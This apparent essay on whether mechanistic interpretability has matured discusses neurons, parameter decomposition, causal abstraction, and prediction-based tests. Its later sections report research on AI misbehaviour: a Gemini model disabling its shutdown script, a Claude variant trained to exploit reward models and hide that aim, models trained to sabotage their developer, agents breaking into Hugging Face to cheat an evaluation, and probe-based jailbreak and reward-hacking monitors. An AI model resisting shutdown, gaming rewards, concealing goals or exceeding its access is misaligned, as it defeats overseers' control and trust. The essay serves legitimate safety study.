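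The case for neurons had started to recover before Cammarata's essay. In 2025, researchers at the AI lab Transluce traced circuits through MLP neurons. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reports that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring latents, and a researcher who uses neurons does not have to train an SAE or account for its errors.

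### Doubts about the big picture

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises three criticisms that MIT Technology Review collected in October. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

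Potts spoke three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which address the first half of his criticism better than the second. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because a person can know what nearly every transistor on a chip does and still have no idea how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Nanda's response also makes sense, given that his team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. Clearer neurons would help the team with some investigations but would not shorten the long tail of messy rules it expects to find.

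Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This uncertainty is probably the most important gap. In the earlier example of two features stored along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron has the same activation for both, so telling them apart requires looking at the second. Neurons also exist only in the MLPs, but the indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads. Some of these heads carry a name and a position at once, and a description of every neuron in GPT-2 would not separate those signals.

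### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition can in principle deal with both, because it divides the weights themselves, including those of attention heads. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training encodes them there. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They split the weights into components that add up to the original weights, and try to minimize how many components are needed for any one input.

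The first requirement alone would allow endless answers. Take a layer that doubles both of its inputs. Its weight matrix is

2  0
0  2

One way to split it is by position:

2  0  +  0  0
0  0     0  2

Another is

1  1  +   1  −1
1  1     −1   1

Both pairs add up to the original. If the layer's inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split is better. On (1, 1), its first component produces the whole output, (2, 2), and its second produces nothing, whereas the split by position needs both components. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the split by position is better. The method therefore finds different components in the same weights depending on the data, so researchers still face the problem of choosing which texts to test.

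Two components might also cancel out. If one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, and a careless researcher would conclude that neither mattered. Braun and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when researchers remove the supposedly inactive components partially and in any combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* keeps this as one of four requirements: components should add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should matter on each input, any set that includes those few should be enough to produce the output, and each component should be as simple as possible.

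The original method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered and kept the highest-scoring few. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including features in superposition and a computation spread over more than one layer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical. It uses smaller components and trains a function to estimate which of them each input needs, so researchers no longer have to decide in advance how many to keep. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* then recovered the two-step induction circuit from a toy transformer, and found components in GPT-2 small for topics such as golf and basketball. The latest work covers a small language model, still far smaller than the models studied with SAEs or at the level of neurons.

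*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a version meant for larger models. Each component of a weight matrix reads one direction, v, from the input x and writes another, u:

output = sum of g × (v · x) × u over all components

Here g is zero when the component plays no part. Almost the same description fits a neuron, which also reads from the stream, switches on or off, and writes a fixed vector. An SAE latent has a similar form. The three differ in where their directions come from. A neuron's directions are the model's own, a component's must add up to the model's weights, and a latent's only have to reconstruct the activations. SAE latents are therefore the least constrained and can most easily represent something the model does not use.

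### Building networks that are easier to read

Leo Gao's group at OpenAI changes the network instead of the method of analysis. It trains weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are forced to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. One model has to close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow every connection in the circuit that does this. One neuron detects the quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text.

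Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, so no company is likely to build a leading chatbot this way. They are more useful as a source of examples. Researchers who know the complete circuit in a sparse model can look for the same steps in an ordinary model, where they would otherwise not know what to expect. Cammarata's essay suggests that ordinary improvements in architecture may also make networks more readable, with less compute, even when nobody intends them to.

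### Working without an agreed unit

Tigges and colleagues write that, on the usual view, researchers must transform a model before normal science can begin. Kuhn's account is less strict, since it allows that chemists who disagreed about atoms could still do normal science. Normal science depends on how much of one group's work another group can use.

Measurements currently transfer between these approaches much better than findings do. inneratom-ai applied Goodfire's loss test to 22 more models within three weeks, and Shone and Dunlap read neurons with a lens that Anthropic had built for the residual stream. But a catalogue of 30 million features is little help to someone who studies neurons, and researchers who study features or neurons can't use a list of parameter components without working out what each one corresponds to. The field therefore has a shared paradigm for experiments but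 several competing paradigms for what researchers are studying.

The best way to choose between the units would be to have each group explain the same behaviours in the same model, with the same ablation and permitted rise in loss. Judges would then use only the written explanations to predict how changing one of the units affects the model on unfamiliar text. The score should account for the length of each explanation, or a huge dictionary would win by describing every case separately. Random directions should be included as a baseline, as Tigges and colleagues did. A tie should go to neurons because they require no extra training. If neurons predicted best in MLPs and parameter components in attention heads, researchers might have to accept more than one basic unit, as chemists did when they found that table salt, unlike water, has no molecules.

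## What counts as an explanation of a network

Researchers who agreed on a basic unit could still disagree about when an account built from those units explains a network. Suppose one group publishes a circuit because its outputs match the model's, and another accepts only circuits whose intermediate steps match too. The second group could reuse the first group's code but would have to redo the analysis before building on the result. Kuhn's puzzles come with rules for what counts as a solution, but interpretability researchers have proposed several sets of rules.

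### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces. They set four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network, not the software around it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions because the software picks words partly at random. This is a fact about the software, since the network gave the same probabilities both times.
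- Ontic: the explanation refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic: the explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" is a law that covers a hot rod, but it gives no mechanism. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them and makes the rod longer.
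- Falsifiable: the explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. "This head copies the name it attends to" passes, because a researcher can change the name and look. "This head helps the model understand context" is too vague to fail.

This definition is more useful as a goal than as a strict requirement. Under the first condition, Google DeepMind's account of why Gemini disabled its shutdown script is not mechanistic, because it relied on the model's written reasoning and a changed prompt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this boundary is an accident of the field's history, and that explaining a network may not be enough to explain systems that use tools or combine several models. The third condition is very demanding. Even the field's best-known circuit is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues never worked out what the MLPs contribute to the indirect-object task.

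Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 gives the right output, but its steps don't match the ones the network used. Explanatory faithfulness assumes that there is one true account for the steps to match, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe there is.

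In 2024 the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how the whole works. They said researchers should uncover the system's functional organisation, using coordinated strategies from the life sciences. By their standard, even a perfect account of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects would be only a small part of an explanation of the model.

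### Choosing between valid explanations

Two explanations of a network can look valid and still contradict each other, as Chughtai's and Stander's groups found. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore collect virtues that make one explanation better than another. Several come from Kuhn, who listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

They give each virtue a mathematical definition. Co-explanation, for example, measures how well an explanation E ties separate observations together:

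co-explanation = log [P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)]

Suppose a researcher observes that a model continues both repeated names and repeated random tokens. In one explanation, these are unrelated facts, each with a probability of ½, so the probability of both is ¼. In another, a single mechanism produces both behaviors, so the model does both or neither, and the probability of both is ½. The second explanation has a co-explanation of log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or one bit, and the first has none. Unification is the average co-explanation over the observations that researchers might make.

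An explanation's simplicity can be defined by the number of things it includes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These definitions can rank explanations differently. For example, an explanation that consists of one enormous lookup table includes only a single thing but has a very long description.

An explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves its score, which is log accuracy minus complexity. Suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −10 and a complexity of 5, for a score of −15. Adding a special rule for one awkward sentence raises the log accuracy to −9 but the complexity to 8. The score falls to −17, so the rule is not worth adding.

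Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat falsifiability and causal steps as essential, and simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between rival explanations. They compared four of the field's methods and found that researchers often neglected simplicity, unification and general principles. A general principle has to be more than a coincidence. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" qualifies, but "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" does not, even if true.

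Interpretability has a few candidate principles. One is that a one-layer transformer cannot form an ordinary induction head, which researchers don't have to rediscover for each new model. More principles of this kind would help connect findings that now stand alone.

A shared list of virtues will not settle every dispute. Kuhn thought two scientists could accept the same list, weigh the items differently and reasonably choose different theories.

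### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction is a more exact standard. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, says which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example based on a test for children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to indicate whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, also holds in the second. An obvious algorithm uses an intermediate variable for each pair, recording whether its objects match, and answers "yes" if the two variables are equal.

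Let each object be 0 or 1. In a simplified form, the network computes

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
q = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) + ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and answers "yes" when y is 0. Each ReLU in the first two lines is a neuron. The sum p is 0 when the first pair match and 1 when they differ, so the two neurons behind p should correspond to the algorithm's first variable.

To test this, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies those two neurons' activations from the second run into the first:

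| Run | p | q | y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Input (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| First input with p's neurons from the second | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm predicts the same result, because changing its first variable from "same" to "different" while the second stays at "different" changes its answer from "no" to "yes". Neither input gives "yes" on its own, so the swap is a real test. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a definite prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

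In a network trained on this task, researchers found no set of whole neurons that corresponded to either variable. They found the variables only after rotating the axes of the hidden layer. *Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 paper on the theory, describes how to translate the activations to the new axes, make the swap there, and translate back. A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training.

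Geiger and colleagues also use this framework to say when part of a network represents something. The part must carry the information, which is all a probe tests. The network must also use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. Setting p to 1 when the first pair match makes the network treat them as different and give the wrong answer, so p meets the third condition.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

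In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether only one explanation can pass tests like these. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

There are several ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two always give the same answer but reach it through different steps. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true in the first, whereas "A without B" and "B without A" are both false in the second.

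Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still gave every correct answer with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 1.5, the same neuron would be read as AND, and the later neurons would have to be read differently too. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

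Starting from an algorithm was no better. Two of 56 formulas for XOR were tested, and both could be matched to the network's neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one interpretation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one.

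These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and some of the 85 circuits may be smaller circuits with unnecessary connections added. A network with two binary inputs also has only four input combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail. Networks that had to compute up to four gates at once had fewer explanations, so language models, which do far more, might have fewer too. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each network may have one true explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe, but the usual tests cannot identify it.

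### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any one-to-one mapping, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof's main assumptions are that no two inputs give the same activations in any layer, and that every layer can lead to every output.

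A complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The match is then no evidence about the network, because the mapping itself has computed the answer. Philosophers had met this problem before. In the 1990s, John Searle complained that, under a loose enough definition of computation, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

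Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex mapping gave a near-perfect match at every stage. With linear mappings, which include rotations, the match followed the model's progress much more closely.

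Restricting researchers to linear mappings therefore blocks the proof, but the restriction needs a justification. Some small recurrent networks store a symbol as a direction and its place in a sequence as the size of the activation, and a linear mapping cannot separate the two. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a non-linear variable of this sort in a pretrained large language model. That evidence makes the restriction reasonable, but it is still an assumption about how networks store information.

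Linear mappings can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A mapping can then use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the value along this halfway direction from "the woman next to the counter" into "the man next to the counter" changes both the neuron and the verb direction, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The usual test therefore gives the false result that the model uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural.

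The arithmetic is the same as in the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, except that the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb. Distributed alignment search, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

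### A logic of inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, approach the problem from the other end. Instead of proposing another score, they set out what researchers may conclude from each kind of evidence. They number their principles from zero, because the first applies to all the others:

0. Ask how far the result depends on the way it was measured.
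1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Distinguish knowing what each part does from knowing how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, then reconsider the choice of unit.

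They take much of their evidence from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The recovery shows that the region isn't simply where the song is produced. Silencing it suddenly also upsets the circuits that receive its signals. Ablating an attention head may mislead researchers in the same way, which is the reason for the third principle.

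An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth. Before a mouse moves, neurons on both sides of one brain region become active in a pattern that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern soon recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both. Evidently, each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on a single side could have shown.

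Researchers need not follow the principles in order, and a single study may cover only one or two. Hu and colleagues hope that a shared logic will turn local findings into cumulative knowledge. It could help, because if a paper claimed only that a head matters, another group would know what to investigate next. But they do not say how much evidence each step requires or address the proof about unrestricted mappings, so two groups could follow every principle and still interpret the XOR network differently.

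### Different purposes and tighter restrictions

One reply to the results on XOR is that a network doesn't need a unique explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while guaranteeing its safety requires a much more precise one. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

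This reply works when the explanations answer different questions or agree on every prediction. It doesn't cover the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed. It also doesn't help when two explanations agree only on the cases researchers have tried. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request because it recognises the danger or because it recognises a test. Both explanations fit everything the model does in the laboratory, but a safety researcher needs to know which is right.

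The other reply is to restrict what counts as a match. Besides requiring mappings to be linear, researchers can test them on inputs they weren't trained on. In the 2025 study of unrestricted mappings, a mapping trained on one set of names failed on another. This is encouraging, because a mapping that had found the model's real variable for word order should work for any names. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, since high interchange intervention accuracy is not enough under the full theory of causal abstraction.

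Some explanations that appear to be rivals may also turn out to be equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows for many mappings between the same network and algorithm. It compares circuits using simplified versions of their activations instead of picking one mapping as correct.

### The standards researchers use

In practice, researchers rely mostly on interventions. They show that a circuit reproduces a behaviour, that changing a part has the predicted effect, or both. Interchange intervention accuracy has become a common score for the predicted effects. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used it on the language model Alpaca, and Mueller and colleagues adopted it for the half of their benchmark that tests whether a method can locate a variable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes causal abstraction as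 a way to unify intervention methods. Few papers score their explanations for simplicity or unification.

Methods that seem to measure the same thing may measure different things. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) compares patching a component with using a gradient to estimate its effect. Suppose the output is the square of an activation that is currently 1. The slope there is 2, so the gradient predicts that raising the activation to 2 will raise the output by 2, but patching shows a rise of 3. Two groups could therefore report different effects for the same head without either making a mistake. Erramilli proposes judging any such estimate by how well it predicts the effects of interventions not used to produce it. In one test, multiplying the gradient estimates by a single correction factor raised the share of variation they predicted from about 82% to 96%.

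Researchers increasingly agree on which evidence is insufficient, but they agree much less on what would be enough. Few would now defend a claim about how a network works based on a probe alone, and critics of causal abstraction use its own tests to show where it fails. The field has become better at rejecting explanations than at accepting them, whereas the people who checked Clairaut's work on the moon could do both. Researchers can still build on an explanation they do not fully accept if the researchers who proposed it report which mappings, inputs and interventions they allowed, because another group can then test it on others.

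## Novel predictions and practical uses as tests of maturity

Researchers who disagree about what makes an explanation correct can still check what it lets them predict and what it lets them do. Kuhn proposed neither test, but a field that did well on both would have a good reason to stop arguing over its foundations.

### Lakatos's test and the engineer's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged research programmes by their predictions. He divided a programme into a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. For example, when astronomers could not account for the motion of the moon's perigee, most kept Newton's law of gravity and looked for the mistake elsewhere. Any programme can survive this way, so Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict previously unknown facts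 and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its members only make adjustments to explain facts that other people have already found.

Clairaut both explained a known fact and predicted a new one. In 1750 he explained a motion of the moon that astronomers had already measured. In November 1758 he calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn had delayed Halley's comet, and that it would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It passed on 13 March. Lakatos later accepted that a known fact can also count in a theory's favor, as long as nobody designed the theory to fit it.

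Engineers instead ask whether a method beats simpler ones at a real task, much as the pragmatic researchers at Google DeepMind do. A method can pass one test and fail the other. A classifier can catch dangerous requests without revealing any new facts, and a surprising prediction about a board game may have no practical use.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. They then tried to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Non-linear probes did this better than linear ones, which fit poorly with the view that networks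 represent features as directions.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg resolved the conflict in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The earlier probes classified discs as black or white. But the model predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. When Nanda and his colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes worked.

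A little algebra shows why the labels mattered. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. Suppose the model stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for black discs has to find numbers a, b and c such that

am + bt + c

is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases, (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), give a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to 2c > 0. The two white cases give 2c < 0 in the same way, so no such numbers exist. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t and has no trouble.

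*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the accuracy of linear probes with the new labels rose from 90.8% at the first of the model's eight layers to 99.5% at the sixth, and then stayed there.

This is the sort of adjustment Lakatos had in mind. The hard core, that features are directions, had met an apparent counterexample, and its defenders changed an assumption about which features the model used. That change alone would only have explained a known result. But the new account also implied that adding a vector to the activations should change a disc's owner and therefore the model's choice of moves, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that it did. They thank Chris Olah for drawing attention to what the results meant for the idea that networks represent features linearly, so they may not have set out to test it. Li and colleagues had already changed the model's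 moves by editing its activations, so the new part of the prediction was that simple vector arithmetic would be enough.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that matched their representations to the board without labelled examples, and they learned very similar board features. This makes it much less likely that the original finding was a peculiarity of one small network. Most of the work since 2022 has used probes, though, and researchers know a good deal about where the models represent the board but less about how they work out which discs to turn over.

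### Modular addition and grokking

In grokking, which researchers at OpenAI had noticed in small networks, a network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. Much later, with no change in the training, it learns to answer the new ones too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in small transformers that learned modular addition, and worked out the complete algorithm the transformers used.

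The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock, and 8 + 7 does leave 3 on a clock. The network only has the sines and cosines of the two angles, but it can combine them with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches:

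score of c = sum over k of cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/n)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, n is 12 for a clock, and k runs over a few frequencies that the network learns in training. With only k = 1, the right answer, 3, scores 1 and the neighbouring answer, 4, scores almost as high, at 0.87. With only k = 5, 3 scores 1 and 4 scores −0.87. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour.

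Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies a trained network used, they could go back through its training and measure how well it did with only those frequencies, or without them. They found three phases: memorisation, then gradual growth of the trigonometric circuit, and finally a clean-up that removed the memorising parts. The circuit had been growing long before performance on new examples improved, so only the network's answers changed suddenly.

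This work explains grokking extremely well but is weak as a prediction. The researchers needed the finished circuit to know which frequencies to track, so at least for the first network, they could measure progress toward grokking only after it had happened. Someone trying to anticipate an unknown ability in a new model would not know what to measure.

A later account, which Barez and colleagues discuss in their survey, did make real predictions. In 2023 Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and that training favours whichever gets the same result with smaller weights. Memorising needs more weight for every extra example, whereas the general circuit needs about the same amount however many there are. Suppose memorising needs 0.1 units of weight per example and the general circuit needs 50 in total (the numbers are invented).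 Training would then favour memorising until there were more than 500 examples.

If so, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising when its training continues on a small enough part of the data. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. They also predicted that networks trained near the critical size might generalise only partly, and found some that did. Nobody had reported either effect before, so these predictions are about as close as the field has come to Halley's prediction of his comet's return. The theory relied on the idea that two circuits compete, which the work on modular addition had supported, but not on the detailed account of sines and cosines that made that work famous.

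### Typographic attacks and induction heads

Goh and colleagues, who reported the "Donald Trump" neuron, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. In 2021 they described neurons that responded to the same idea in several forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of the comic-book hero. If a picture and a word activate the same neuron, writing a word on an object might make the model mistake the object for something else. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

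Someone who had never studied CLIP's neurons might have tried to fool it with written words, since it had learned from captions and the internet is full of pictures containing words. Goh and colleagues found a finance neuron that responded both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When they put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP called it a piggy bank. This is stronger evidence, because the attack does not use the words "piggy bank" and would be hard to think of without having seen the neuron. It also revealed a weakness in a model that people were using, which the work on Othello and addition could not do. A thorough tester could still have found the attack by trying thousands of symbols on pictures, but looking inside the model made the search much shorter.

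Olsson and colleagues used induction heads to explain a sudden improvement in in-context learning after they had seen it, but they also correctly predicted that changing the attention keys would let one-layer models improve as well. That prediction depended on knowing that the usual mechanism takes two steps. Their broader suggestion about large models held up less well in Yin and Steinhardt's tests.

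### An audit with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known practical trial, a game that Anthropic ran for four teams of researchers, one of them from outside the company. A separate group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an objective kept secret from the teams, which had about three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

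The objective involved reward models, which imitate human ratings and so determine which answers a language model learns to give. The researchers wrote fictional articles and memos claiming that reward models make 52 odd mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it to conceal this aim.

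| Team | What it could use | How it found the planted documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Through an SAE latent | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Collected odd behaviours, then found an SAE latent | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Tricked the model into hints, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | The model's answers only | Did not find them | Over 70 |

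SAEs appear to have worked well here. A single researcher on the first team ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active latents, and found one for mistakes in reward models. The passages that activated it included the planted documents.

Marks and colleagues then gave the same sentence to a simpler tool, an ordinary semantic search, which uses a small, separate model to find documents with similar meanings. A planted document ranked 20th out of millions, even though only one document in 10,000 was planted. The search did not use the model under investigation, so the SAE may have succeeded only because both the sentence and the documents were about badly behaved AI.

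The SAE had an advantage in other cases. When the researchers gave the search an example of the behaviour itself, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, it usually failed, while the SAE still pointed to the right latent. The researchers also found 83 latents that were nearly always active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, two of which were about mistakes in reward models. This suggests that the SAE could find information in the model that did not appear in its output. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these comparisons, and a blind auditor might not have thought to run them.

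Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the activations. The third team had the model's weights but never used them. Its members wrote the opening of a private note in the model's voice and let the model finish it. The model mentioned reward models, even though its training had covered tricks of this kind. The fourth team could have used the same trick but had no data to search afterwards. The teams also differed in size and skill, and four teams are too few for a fair comparison. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can in principle help with such audits, but that they would need more blind trials to be confident that it helps in practice.

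### Auditing benchmarks in 2026

More trials with people are hard to arrange. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, that they vary in skill, and that there are too few experts to recruit. AI agents can start afresh each time. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that outside groups could test their own methods on it.

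Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, on an automated version of the game. They gave it to agents that had to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. The agents beat the baselines, and some succeeded without the model's training data. This matters because outside auditors will often lack that data, and the only human team without it failed in the original game. The comparison is loose, though, because that team also couldn't see the model's activations.

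Other results from 2026 are less favourable. In tests on models with various hidden behaviours, interpretability tools sometimes helped an auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools that used only the models' outputs. Models that learned their behaviour from planted documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, so the original game, which used planted documents, may have made every method look good.

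In another blind game, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The models did this mostly when Anthropic's own staff used them. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that auditing caught the overt saboteurs, but only because people read the transcripts. Automated agents alone missed the subtler sabotage. Reading transcripts, which requires no theory of networks, is therefore the baseline that interpretability has to beat here.

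### Probes on deployed models

The same review reports a clearer success. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes to catch jailbreaks in deployed systems. Probes cost several orders of magnitude less to run than the obvious alternative, a second language model that reads every conversation. The companies combine the two by having the probe check every conversation and pass suspicious ones to the language model.

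Suppose the classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the probe costs 0.001, and the probe passes on 2% of conversations (the numbers are invented). The average cost is

0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.021

or about a fiftieth of the cost of using the classifier every time. The weakness of this arrangement is that the classifier never sees an attack that the probe misses. If the probe catches 98% of attacks and the classifier recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

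Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, and training one takes only labelled examples. Catching jailbreaks with probes is a real use of a model's internals, and it is efficient enough to pass the engineer's test, but it doesn't depend on circuits or on any particular view of what a feature is.

Probes may become more valuable as models put less of their reasoning into words. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) announced probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Goodfire's example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. Its researchers found an internal signal that accompanies such behaviour and built probes to detect it in real time. That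 signal need not be the model's knowledge that it is cheating, so the probes do not prove the title's claim. They can still serve as an alarm, but the alarm will stop working if further training breaks the link between the signal and the behaviour. Only someone who knew why the two went together could predict that failure.

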